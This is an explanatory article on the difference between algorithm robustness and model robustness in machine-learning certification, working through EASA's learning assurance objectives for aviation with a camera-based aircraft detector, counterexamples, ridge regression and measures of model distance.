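# Algorithm robustness and model robustness in machine-learning certification

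## How a model is trained and what certification asks for

Developers of machine-learning systems may have to demonstrate algorithm robustness and model robustness before a regulator allows the systems into safety-related service, above all in aviation. Algorithm robustness means that small changes to the training data lead the training procedure to a similar model. Model robustness means that a single trained model keeps its input-output relations when its inputs change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence of both in its guidance on machine learning, but it uses the word "stability" in connection with both, which makes them easy to confuse.

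*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) uses as its worked example a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean, in which a neural network searches camera images for nearby aircraft. Suppose a developer has trained such a detector on a hundred thousand photographs. Algorithm robustness concerns whether training would have produced much the same detector if a few hundred of those photographs had been replaced with others taken in another week. Model robustness concerns whether the trained detector still reports the same aircraft in the same place when sensor noise slightly alters an image.

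An engineer could answer the question about noise using only the detector and some images, but answering the question about the photographs requires at least one more round of training or a mathematical argument about the training procedure.

### From photographs to a model

EASA's guidance deals mainly with supervised learning, in which every training example includes the desired answer. For the camera, an example is an image and a label, which gives the position of each aircraft that a person has marked in the image. These labels contain errors. Training aims to approximate a function that nobody knows how to program directly, one that takes an image and returns the positions of the aircraft in it.

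A short formula keeps the parts apart:

f = A(S, r)

Here S is the training set of labelled examples. A is the learning algorithm, meaning the whole procedure that turns S into a model, including its code and all its settings. The random choices made during training are r. The trained model is f, a fixed function that takes an image x and returns an answer f(x). Studying algorithm robustness means changing S and observing how f changes, while studying model robustness means changing x while f stays fixed.

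In a neural network, f consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Write θ for all the weights together and f_θ for the network with those weights. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss. With n examples, each an image x_i with label y_i, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the network's answer and the label. The usual procedure sets the weights to small random values, takes a handful of examples (a batch), works out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little way:

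θ_new = θ − η · ∇L_batch(θ)

The gradient ∇L_batch gives the direction, and the step size η is one of the settings the developer chooses. The procedure repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

In the formula, each example changes the weights every time it is used, so the weights depend on the data. The random choices are the starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers usually control both with a random seed, a number from which the computer generates its "random" values, so that the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same order. A neural network's loss typically has many low-lying regions, and a different start or order can lead the training into a different one.

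Hardware matters because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors add thousands of terms, in an order that can vary between machines and sometimes between runs on the same machine. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the sixteenth digit can grow. In the formula, the machine and its software count as part of A, and any remaining variation between runs counts as part of r.

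In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) split the error of a trained model into three parts. Approximation error is the distance between the true function and the best function in the chosen family of models. It would remain even with unlimited data. Estimation error arises because S is only a sample, so the best function for S differs from the best function overall. Optimisation error arises when training settles in a local minimum of the loss and misses the best function for S. Swapping photographs affects the estimation error, and a new seed mostly affects the optimisation error. A developer who gets different results from two trainings will want to know which error is responsible, because more data may reduce the estimation error without changing the optimisation error.

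Developers keep two sets of labelled examples separate from the training set. They use the validation set during development to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the step size or the number of layers. They hold back the test set until they have chosen a single model, then use it to estimate how that model will perform on new images. For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the training or validation set. It also warns that a developer who improves the model after a poor test result may have made the test set unusable and may need a new one. Cima and colleagues similarly note that testing several models on one test set invalidates the guarantee of performance on new data unless the developer controls the process carefully.

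If the developer trains twenty candidates and keeps the one with the best validation score, the validation images affect the choice of f, even though they were never used to compute gradients. A full description of A therefore has to include that selection.

### What learned weights do to conventional assurance

To get conventional aviation software approved, engineers document how the code follows from the requirements on the aircraft. They break those requirements down into system requirements, then software requirements, and finally code, and they record which requirement each line of code serves. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test or a function that nobody asked for. For example, if a requirement calls for an alert when another aircraft is less than 30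 seconds away, a reviewer can find the comparison with 30 in the code, and a tester can try 29 and 31.

How much of this work a developer must do depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Aviation standards assign each item a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects are minor, and E, where there are none. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function for a first trial with the American regulator because it is at level D, and the pilot is free to ignore the advice. EASA has said it will not initially accept machine-learning components at level A or B.

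Learned weights break the chain in the middle because nobody can point to the weight that serves the requirement "detect a glider against cloud". That ability, if the network has it, is spread over many weights that also serve its other functions. Much of the requirement was also never written down and is contained in the labelled photographs instead. Coverage fails too because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, practically every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test image can yield 100% coverage while proving almost nothing. The industry's own gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, starts from the position that engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for such systems.

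According to Delseny and colleagues, instructions determine what classical software does, whereas data determine what a learned component does. They add that learning is stochastic, while classical software is essentially deterministic. However, the randomness is in A. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, f returns the same answer to the same image, apart from rounding. An assessor cannot tell from the weights why f gives that answer and has to examine the data and the procedure that produced f, which is why A is scrutinised at all. EASA (2026) similarly told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

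### The W-shaped process

EASA replaces the broken chain with learning assurance, which is all the planned work meant to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must also meet its requirements, perform well enough on new data and be sufficiently robust. EASA set this out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is meant to prepare for binding rules but is not binding itself. EASA (2026) has since released a third issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and systems with greater autonomy.

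Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left arm, code at the bottom, and tests going up the right arm. EASA and Daedalean extended the V into a W to include training. A dotted line across the W separates the steps that ordinary system development already covers, above the line, from those specific to learning, below it. In *MLEAP*, a research project carried out for EASA, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues show the W running alongside both the V for the aircraft's conventional parts and the safety assessment. The table follows the W from top left to top right.

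| Step | What the developer does | What comes under judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Writes the requirements for the learned component and defines its operating conditions | The requirements |
| Data management | Collects, labels and prepares the data, and divides them into three sets | The data, including S |
| Learning process management | Chooses the model family, loss, settings and computers | The plan for A |
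| Model training | Runs A on S and compares candidates on the validation set | **A**: can the developer reproduce the training? |
| Learning process verification | Examines the outcome, with the test set among other means | **A**: stability of the learning algorithm. **f**: performance, stability, robustness in adverse conditions |
| Model implementation | Converts f for the computer on board | Each conversion |
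| Inference model verification | Repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted model | The converted form of **f** |
| Data and learning verification | Confirms that the data were suitable and the earlier checks complete | The evidence itself |
| Requirements verification | Checks the component within the whole system | The system |

The operating conditions in the first row are called the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges and distributions of conditions in which the model is designed to work. For the camera, these would include altitude, time of day and weather, as well as camera-specific conditions such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. The ODD affects both kinds of robustness. It determines which photographs belong in S. It also determines how much noise or blur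 the finished detector has to tolerate, because EASA wants the disturbances used in stability tests to be representative of the ODD.

In data management, the developer then checks whether the photographs cover the ODD. One method EASA describes is to divide the ODD's ranges into boxes and count the photographs in each. If a box is empty, such as the one for low sun with haze, the training set has no photographs of a condition in which the camera will operate.

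Learning process management comes before training. The developer specifies A, including the loss function and the method for setting the initial weights, and sets acceptable levels of stability and robustness. The developer also confirms that the system will not continue learning in service.

Algorithm robustness is first assessed at the training stage. EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and links this to choosing a model family that is flexible enough for the task but not so flexible that it fits noise in the training data.

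The confusion starts in learning process verification, which assesses the learning algorithm A and the trained model f in consecutive objectives that both use the word "stability". For the algorithm, EASA means stability under disturbances during development: replaced data points, noise in the training data, wrong labels and different random starting weights. For the model, it means stability under disturbances in operation, such as sensor noise, anywhere in the ODD. A further objective covers the model's behaviour in adverse conditions like snow and fog, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on inputs constructed to fool it.

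After that step, A is no longer used. To implement the model, the developer freezes f, turns its weights into constants, removes anything needed only for training, and may switch to a simpler number format. The result is the inference model, which will run on the aircraft. It can differ slightly from f, so EASA has the developer repeat the model's tests on it. The learning algorithm is not examined again, because the conversion does not change it.

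EASA's provisions for later changes follow the same boundaries. If a developer keeps the photographs but moves to a newer version of the training software, A has changed, and the objectives for training and for learning process verification apply again. If only the onboard computer changes, those objectives do not apply again, and the developer only has to implement and verify the inference model. A company that buys a ready-made model and converts it for its own hardware may rely on the supplier's documentation for the stability of the learning algorithm, if that documentation is good enough, but it must itself verify the model's stability and robustness.

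## The two properties defined, and why neither implies the other

EASA defines both properties in ordinary words. As the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) puts them, perturbed training data should not change the model "a lot", and a trained model should withstand "small" perturbations of its input. (The names "algorithm robustness" and "model robustness" resemble the title of a project task in *MLEAP Project* (2023), EASA's slides for stakeholders.) An engineer needs numbers to test for "a lot" or "small", and the two definitions need different numbers.

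### The two inequalities

With numbers put in, each property becomes an inequality:

Algorithm robustness: d(A(S, r), A(S′, r)) ≤ ε for every training set S′ close to S

Model robustness: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ τ for every input x′ close to x

S′ is a slightly altered training set and x′ a slightly altered input. The function d measures how much two models differ, and ε and τ are tolerances the developer must choose. For the aircraft detector, |f(x) − f(x′)| might be the distance in pixels between the positions it outputs for a clean image and for a noisy copy of it.

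| | Algorithm robustness | Model robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The training set, from S to S′ | The input, from x to x′ |
| What stays fixed | The learning algorithm, its settings and seed, and the inputs used for the comparison | The trained model and all its weights |
| What the engineer compares | Two models | Two outputs of one model |
| Cost of one more comparison | Another training run | Another evaluation of f |

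In learning theory, two training sets usually count as "close" if they differ in a single example. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, express this as a Hamming distance of 1, where the Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two lists differ. If a developer replaces 300 of the detector's 100,000 photographs, the new training set is at distance 300 from the old one. If no single replacement can change the result by more than β, then 300 replacements change it by at most 300β, since at worst the changes add up.

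Counting changed examples works for replaced photographs and wrong labels, but badly for noise, which EASA also lists as a disturbance of the training data. Adding a trace of noise to all 100,000 photographs gives a Hamming distance of 100,000, even if nobody could see the difference. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) avoids this problem by specifying the set of all alternative training sets that a developer finds plausible. If the scale used to weigh the samples may be off by 5 grams, the set contains every version of the data in which each weight is within 5 grams of the recorded value.

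Their main illustration is a model that proposes salaries for new employees. Trained on the company's records, it proposes $73,000 for one applicant. Changing two labels raises that to about $78,000. In the alternative datasets, each woman's recorded salary can be up to $10,000 higher, to correct for discrimination. Across all these datasets, the proposal ranges from $68,000 to $83,000, so for this applicant the inequality holds with ε = $10,000 and fails with ε = $5,000. Meyer and colleagues admit that the choice of alternatives is a judgement. Someone who thinks the company overpaid its men, rather than underpaid its women, will choose a different set and may reach a different verdict.

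The definition also needs a convention for the random choices r. The inequality above uses the same r on both sides, so the developer trains twice with the same seed. In theory this isolates the effect of the data, but in practice removing an example usually makes the same seed produce a different shuffle, so the order of the data changes too. The alternative is to average over seeds. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) defines stability for randomised algorithms this way, by comparing the expected loss before and after one example changes. Averaging can hide differences between runs. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and tosses a coin to return either "always positive" or "always negative" has the same expected loss for every training set, so it is perfectly stable in this sense, yet two runs with different seeds have a 50% chance of disagreeing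 on every input.

Researchers also call individual inputs "robust" or "stable", and these terms can refer to either property. For Meyer and colleagues, an input is robust if training on any of the alternative datasets changes its prediction by no more than ε. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* uses a stricter version, in which the predicted class may not change at all. In its example, an engineer may remove up to two numbers from a set of 13, each labelled black or white. That leaves 92 possible training sets, and the simple decision tree learned from any of them labels the number 5 white. Because the training set varies while the input stays at 5, this is algorithm robustness, examined at one input. *Mathematical conditions for Domain Stability* (2024), by contrast, calls an input a stable point of a classifier if the classifier gives the same label to everything within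 some distance δ of it. This is model robustness, since it concerns changes to the input of a fixed classifier.

### Two counterexamples

A learning algorithm could return a model that gives every input the majority label in the training set. If the training set has 51 positive labels and 50 negative ones, the model outputs "positive" for every input. Changing one of the 51 positive labels to negative makes the new model output "negative" for every input. A change to one label in 101 flips every output, so algorithm robustness fails as badly as it can. Yet both models are perfectly robust to input noise because neither uses x, so |f(x) − f(x′)| is zero however far apart x and x′ are.

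The failure depends on the labels being nearly tied. With 80 positive labels and 21 negative ones, 30 labels would have to change to flip the answer. The same algorithm can therefore satisfy the inequality around one training set and violate it around another, so a developer who claims algorithm robustness has to specify the training set.

The jump also depends on the answer being yes or no. If the algorithm returned the average label instead, counting positive as +1 and negative as −1, the same change would move the output from +1/101 to −1/101, a difference of about 0.02. The jump comes entirely from the last step, which turns a number near zero into a decision. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, show a more general result about uniform stability, a strict condition that puts one bound β on the change in loss for every training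 set and every input when one example is replaced. If an algorithm's models answer only +1 or −1 and it meets this condition with β below 1, it must return the same model for every training set. A yes-or-no answer cannot change by a little, so a bound below 1 means that replacing one example changes no answer anywhere. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any training set into any other, so the model must be the same for all of them.

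The aircraft detector's learning algorithm may look stable when the developer compares the confidence scores of two trained detectors, but a few images near the threshold will still switch between "aircraft" and "no aircraft". A rule that forbids any change in these decisions will reject every algorithm that learns anything.

The second learning algorithm discards the training set and always returns the same model:

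f(x) = sign(sin(1000x))

The output is +1 where the sine is positive and −1 where it is negative. A developer can replace the entire training set without changing this model, so d is zero by any sensible measure and algorithm robustness is perfect. But sin(1000x + π) = −sin(1000x), so shifting an input by π/1000, about 0.003, flips the output (except at the isolated points where the sine is zero). If the inputs are spread evenly, shifting them all by just 0.001 still flips about 32% of the outputs.

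The definition of algorithm robustness allows such a model. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that uniform stability favours no particular form of model and depends only on how sensitive the algorithm's output is to small changes in the training set. The sine rule changes sign 318 times between x = 0 and x = 1, yet it meets the condition as well as a straight line would.

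It also exposes a gap in the "stable point" definition. The output is constant between neighbouring zeros of the sine, so almost every input counts as stable because the label holds in some neighbourhood around it, even though δ is never above 0.0016. A requirement for model robustness therefore has to fix δ beforehand, based on the noise the sensor actually produces.

Neither property implies the other, even if nobody would train either of these models, but invented examples can't establish how often a system has one property without the other in practice. Rules like the second one are also accepted in conventional software. No training data can change the 30-second traffic alert, yet it switches from silence to alarm when the input moves from 30.01 to 29.99 seconds.

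### A case where the two move together

Ridge regression shows how one setting can affect both properties. In its simplest form it fits a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, by choosing the w that minimises

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second is a penalty on large w, and its strength λ is a setting that the developer chooses. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

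w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

For the training examples (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), Σxy and Σx² both equal 14. If somebody mislabels the last example as 0 instead of 3, Σxy falls to 5, while Σx² stays at 14.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| w with the correct labels | 1 | 0.5 |
| w with the last label changed to 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Change in w | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Change in output when x shifts by 0.1 (correct labels) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
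| Output at x = 3, where the correct answer is 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The penalty doubles the denominator, which halves the sensitivity to both the label and the input. But it also introduces a systematic error, shown in the last row: the data lie exactly on the line y = x, and the regularised model misses it by half. This error is the bias in the trade-off between bias and variance, where variance is how much the fit changes from one training set to another.

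Regularisation helps the developer little in this example. The wrong label cuts w by 64% in both columns, so the penalty has not reduced the relative sensitivity. Even after the mislabelling, the unregularised fit of 0.36 is closer to the true value of 1 than the regularised fit of 0.18. Regularisation is useful when a flexible model would otherwise fit the noise in a small dataset. EASA calls it a typical remedy for that situation and adds that a developer may not need it when the examples far outnumber the model's parameters. A very large λ gives w close to 0 and a model that hardly reacts to its training data or its inputs. Neither inequality includes a term for accuracy, so both are worth having only alongside a separate accuracy requirement.

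More data has a different effect from a larger λ. If the three examples are repeated a hundred times, Σx² is 1,400, and changing one label at x = 3 from 3 to 0 with λ = 0 moves w only from 1 to 0.994. The learning algorithm is a hundred times less sensitive to a single wrong label, but the model is exactly as sensitive to its input as before, because its slope is still 1. A developer who responds to poor model robustness by collecting more of the same photographs may therefore improve the algorithm's robustness instead.

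The formula also gives the effect of any label error without retraining. If the label of example j changes by Δ, then w changes by x_j·Δ/(Σx² + λ). With the original three examples and λ = 0, an error of 3 shifts w by 0.21 at x = 1 and by 0.64 at x = 3, so some labels are more important to check than others. Meyer and colleagues use the multivariable version of this formula to calculate exactly how far label errors can move a prediction. Neural networks have no such closed formula for their weights, which is one reason algorithm robustness is much harder to establish for them.

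### How to measure the distance between two models

Comparing two models was easy in the ridge example because each had one weight, and the difference between the weights described the difference between the lines. With a neural network, the developer has to choose the measure of difference, d, and a poor choice can reverse the conclusion.

The distance between the weights is the obvious candidate, and it is misleading. Take a tiny network with two neurons:

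f(x) = 1·max(0, 2x) + 3·max(0, −x)

The network's weights, listing the two inside the brackets and then the two in front, are (2, −1, 1, 3). Swapping the neurons changes the list to (−1, 2, 3, 1) but leaves the function the same, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The straight-line distance between the two lists is √26, or about 5.1, while the distance from the original list to a list of four zeros is only about 3.9. By this measure, a network that outputs 0 for every input is closer to the original than the swapped network is. A layer of 100 neurons has roughly 10^158 possible orderings, and nothing makes two training runs settle on the same one.

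Two models with nearly equal weights can also give very different answers. If the 1000 in the sine rule becomes 1001, a 0.1% change, the new model gives the opposite answer to the original on almost every input near x = π.

Theorists still use weight distance, but they also assume a limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual proof, which first bounds how far the weights can move and then uses this limit to guarantee that close weights give close losses. Networks with distant weights can also have close losses, so a large weight distance between two trained networks is no evidence that they behave differently.

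A second candidate for d is the difference in average loss, or in accuracy. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes models as similar, for the purposes of uniform stability, if the difference in their performance is bounded. Loss depends only on outputs, so the order of the neurons no longer matters. But an average doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose two binary classifiers each misclassify 500 of 10,000 images, with no image in common. Both have 95% accuracy, and the difference in average loss is zero. Yet they disagree on all 1,000 images that one of them gets wrong, which is 10% of the total.

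The third measure, the disagreement rate, picks this up directly, since it is the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs. For two binary classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ that are both wrong on a share o of the inputs,

disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2o

If the two classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, o is 5% and they never disagree. If their mistakes are statistically independent, o is 0.25% and they disagree on 9.5% of inputs. Two classifiers with this same accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of inputs.

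The gap comes from the order of averaging and subtracting. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, averaging each classifier's loss and then subtracting gives 0, while taking the absolute difference on each input and then averaging gives 10%. The majority rule is the extreme case. If half of all inputs are truly positive, "always positive" and "always negative" are each wrong half the time, so their average losses are equal. A developer who measured d by average loss would certify the rule as perfectly stable, although one changed label reverses every answer.

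Model robustness has the same ambiguity. The MLEAP Consortium found no proper definition of algorithmic stability in the ISO/IEC standards, but they do define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A classifier could meet that definition even if sensor noise changed 5% of its answers from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong. Its accuracy would stay the same, but its answers would change on a tenth of the images, so it would not have maintained its input-output relations in EASA's sense.

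For certification, the disagreement rate is usually the most informative of the three. The engineer also needs no labels to measure it, only inputs from the operational design domain. For detectors that return positions, the engineer can count, for example, the images on which two detectors place an aircraft more than five pixels apart. The weakness of the rate is that it is an average. If low sun with haze makes up 0.1% of operating conditions, two detectors could disagree on every such image and the overall rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. Reporting the rate separately for each operating condition would reveal this disagreement.

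The strictest option is to let d be the largest difference between the two models on any input. It is hard to establish, but it makes evidence about one property useful for the other. Suppose that input noise moves the outputs of f by at most τ, and that retraining moves no output by more than ε. Then the same noise moves the outputs of the retrained model f′ by at most τ + 2ε:

|f′(x) − f′(x′)| ≤ |f′(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f′(x′)| ≤ ε + τ + ε

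If noise shifts the position reported by the original detector f by at most 2 pixels, and retraining shifts the reported position by at most 1 on any image, then noise can shift the retrained detector's report by at most 4 pixels (1 + 2 + 1). This bound requires f to be robust, so algorithm robustness alone is still not enough to prove model robustness. The bound no longer holds if we know only that retraining changes the answer on 1% of images, because those could all be the images where noise matters most.

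## What aviation guidance and other rules require

EASA's objectives for algorithm robustness and model robustness contain no numbers. The applicant, the company seeking approval, proposes and defends its own tolerances, while EASA prescribes the kind of evidence. EASA asks for documented verification of a trained model across the whole operational design domain and an analysis for a learning algorithm, but it has written far less about what the analysis must contain. None of these objectives is law yet, although EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules.

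### From a joint report to numbered objectives

EASA's concern with the learning algorithm goes back to its first project with Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. EASA described the resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, as a first major step in defining learning assurance. According to Cima and colleagues, much of the project dealt with generalisation, or how well performance measured during development will hold on new data. In section 6.4.1, EASA and Daedalean identified fluctuations in the training data, such as replaced points, noise and wrong labels, as a possible source of instability.

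EASA consulted on draft guidance in April 2021 and published its first concept paper that December, for systems that assist a human. Issue 02, from March 2024, also covers systems that work in a team with a human. In that issue EASA turned the concern from section 6.4.1 into a numbered objective, LM-11, and gave the trained model two objectives of its own, LM-12 and LM-13. (LM stands for learning management. The objectives for the converted model begin with IMP, for implementation.)

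The definitions are uneven. For the stability of the model, EASA gives an inequality:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

An input within δ of x must produce an output within ε of the original output. This ε corresponds to the tolerance τ in the earlier definition of model robustness. For the learning algorithm, EASA gives no bound more precise than "a lot", so the applicant has to decide how to measure the distance between models, how large a change in the data to consider, and how to treat the random seed.

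The inequality itself needs interpreting, because yes-or-no answers cause the same problem here as in uniform stability. If an image from the ODD that contains an aircraft is changed, in steps smaller than δ, into one that doesn't, a detector that gets both images right must switch its answer from 1 (yes) to 0 (no) at some step. When ε is below 1, that switch violates the inequality. An applicant can instead apply the inequality to the confidence score, before the threshold turns it into a decision, or set aside a margin around the threshold and report how much of the ODD falls inside it.

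### Limits set before training

Objective LM-02 requires the applicant to document the requirements for training before it starts, including acceptable levels of bias, variance, model stability and model robustness. EASA lets the applicant choose levels that suit the use case, but the disturbances must represent the ODD. For example, if the camera's noise in service reaches 3% of full brightness, showing that the detector tolerates 0.5% is of little use.

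Setting the limits first keeps an applicant from choosing a tolerance because the finished model happens to meet it. EASA makes this point about a related task, checking that the data are representative, when it warns against justifying a method after the fact.

LM-02 lists the stability of the model but not the stability of the learning algorithm. The nearest entry is variance, which also concerns changes in the training set. EASA does not ask for a limit on the algorithm's instability, but the list is open-ended, so an applicant could add one, for instance that two retrained detectors may disagree on at most 1% of images in any weather.

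EASA's objective LM-07-SL, which applies only to supervised learning, links reproducible training to the choice of model family. EASA expects an overly complex family to have high variance and therefore to train less reproducibly.

EASA suggests several ways of resampling the data to estimate the variance, and these change the training set by very different amounts. The jackknife leaves out one example at a time. The bootstrap, applied to a set of 100,000 photographs, makes 100,000 random draws and returns each photograph before the next draw, so the new set contains about 63,000 different photographs and omits about 37,000. A model that barely changes when one photograph is removed may change much more when 37,000 are, so an applicant who reports small changes between models has to specify the method.

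"Reproducible" has a second sense in the same guidance. Under CM-01, the configuration management objective, the applicant keeps the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control, and reproducibility is one of the listed principles. These records support exact repeatability, meaning that the same data, code, seed and hardware give the same model. Training can be perfectly repeatable even if changing one label would make the resulting model reverse every answer. EASA's glossary defines neither "reproducibility" nor "repeatability", and LM-11 uses "repeatability" where LM-07-SL uses "reproducibility". Applicants would do well to state which sense each piece of evidence supports.

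LM-08 then requires the estimated bias and variance of the selected model to meet the limits from LM-02. This still doesn't set a pass mark for algorithm robustness, because EASA proposes to measure variance as the statistical variance of the in-sample error (the error on the training data) and doesn't specify what should vary.

One reading is that a single model's error varies from image to image. Suppose one detector misplaces aircraft by 2 pixels on every training image, while another is exact on three images out of four and 8 pixels off on the fourth. Both have a mean error of 2 pixels, but the variance is 0 for the first and 12 for the second. This variance is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how the error would change if the model were retrained.

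On the other reading, the error varies between training runs. This at least concerns the algorithm, but it still misses the failure of the majority rule with 51 positive and 50 negative labels. Changing one positive label to negative reverses every answer, but the rule is wrong on 50 of its 101 training examples both before and after the change, so the variance of its in-sample error is zero.

Another objective, LM-04, brings in the learning algorithm by a different route. The applicant has to provide a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error seen in development and the error in operation. EASA's example depends on the complexity of the model family:

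gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails (a different δ from the one for inputs), and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. For n = 100,000, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.55, so the true error rate could be 55 percentage points above the measured one. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that rely on a large test set. Learning theorists can also derive bounds from the stability of the learning algorithm, so an applicant with good evidence for LM-11 might be able to reuse it for LM-04.

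### An analysis for the algorithm, verification for the model

LM-11 calls only for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA's accompanying note on how to comply repeats the data disturbances from section 6.4.1 and adds other sources of instability that an applicant may also consider: random initial weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings such as the step size.

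In the formula f = A(S, r), the data disturbances change S, new starting weights change r, and a different optimiser or step size changes A. If applicants vary all three at once and the resulting models differ, they can't tell whether to clean the labels or fix the optimiser. Varying one at a time takes more training runs, but applicants can then tell which change made the models differ and what to fix.

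LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD and document the verification. The test cases must include ordinary conditions, edge cases (one operating condition near its limit), corner cases (several near their limits at once) and singular points, where the function stops behaving smoothly.

| | LM-11 | LM-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The learning algorithm | The trained model |
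| What the applicant delivers | An analysis | A documented verification |
| Disturbances | Replaced data, noise in the training data, wrong labels; optionally starting weights, optimiser and settings | Expected changes to the input, such as sensor noise |
| Conditions to cover | None specified | The whole ODD |
| Acceptable level under LM-02 | Not on the list | On the list |
| Later check that the work is complete | None specific to it | LM-16, which includes coverage of the whole ODD |

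LM-11 is the weaker objective because EASA sets so few requirements for the analysis. Analysis itself is an accepted way to verify something in aviation, alongside review and testing. One applicant could train the detector twenty times on altered data and report the disagreement rate for each kind of weather. Another could cite a theorem about the training method and argue that its assumptions roughly hold. Both would have provided an analysis, and an assessor would have no basis in the objective's wording for rejecting the second.

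EASA gives no reason for the difference, but cost is a plausible one, since each comparison for LM-11 takes another training run. It is also only f that flies. If a developer trained an excellent model with a fickle algorithm, passengers would be exposed to the model alone. (Why EASA cares about the algorithm all the same is the subject of the next section.)

The lack of detail extends beyond LM-11. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA has set objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for achieving them. An applicant can at least infer a test plan for the model from the ODD, but there is no equivalent agreed description of the other training sets that a developer could just as well have collected.

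LM-13 covers the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. EASA wants edge and corner cases tested under both LM-12 and LM-13, but LM-13 is more about how well the model performs than whether its output stays the same. EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. If a detector misses a glider in a clear image and misses it again when sensor noise alters the image, it passes a stability test because its output has not changed, even though it never detected the glider. In fog, the engineer often has no clear image of the same scene for comparison and can only count how many aircraft the detector finds.

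The tests for LM-13 also include inputs from outside the ODD, where it is less clear what "maintaining performance" means. For example, a camera designed for daylight is not expected to find aircraft at night. EASA separately requires the applicant to specify how the component will detect such inputs, so the right response may be a warning that the detector's output should not be trusted.

Finally, LM-13 covers adversarial inputs, which are constructed to make the model fail. EASA considers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, promising here but so far limited to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of particular inputs. It suggests using an optimisation program to search for adversarial inputs, adding them to the training data and retraining the model.

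That remedy involves both algorithm robustness and model robustness. Adding the adversarial images changes S, so the next run of A produces a new model, and the evidence for LM-12 applies only to the old one. The applicant can repeat the whole verification or try to show that retraining changed no output by more than a known amount, which is a much stronger claim than an analysis under LM-11 normally supports. An applicant who repeats this process five times with an unstable algorithm may fix one weakness each time and introduce another.

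### After conversion, purchase or change

When the applicant repeats LM-12 and LM-13 on the inference model, they become IMP-09 and IMP-10. (The MLEAP Consortium numbers these two IMP-08 and IMP-09. In the concept paper, IMP-08 is the evaluation on the test set.)

EASA suggests tests for the trained model that include adversarial inputs, but for the inference model it lists only edge cases, corner cases and inputs from outside the ODD. Converting a network to a simpler number format shifts its outputs slightly, and adversarial inputs are effective where margins are thin. An image that narrowly failed to fool the trained model could therefore fool the converted one. An applicant can close this gap under IMP-06, which requires verification that the conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal ones.

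Bought-in models are a harder case because the buyer, who has the aircraft, does not have the training data. EASA distinguishes models that the buyer still has to convert from those delivered as a finished inference model, already verified on a target platform. For both types, the supplier's documentation may satisfy LM-11. The buyer carries out LM-12 and LM-13 itself for the first type. It skips them for the second but must still perform IMP-09 and IMP-10, so it tests stability and robustness in either case.

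If the supplier's documentation is inadequate, LM-11 applies to the buyer in full. But EASA expects the buyer to assemble only a test set, and a buyer without the training data or training code cannot retrain on altered data. Testing the model further does not help, because model robustness is not evidence of algorithm robustness. The buyer has to get the missing evidence from the supplier or find another model.

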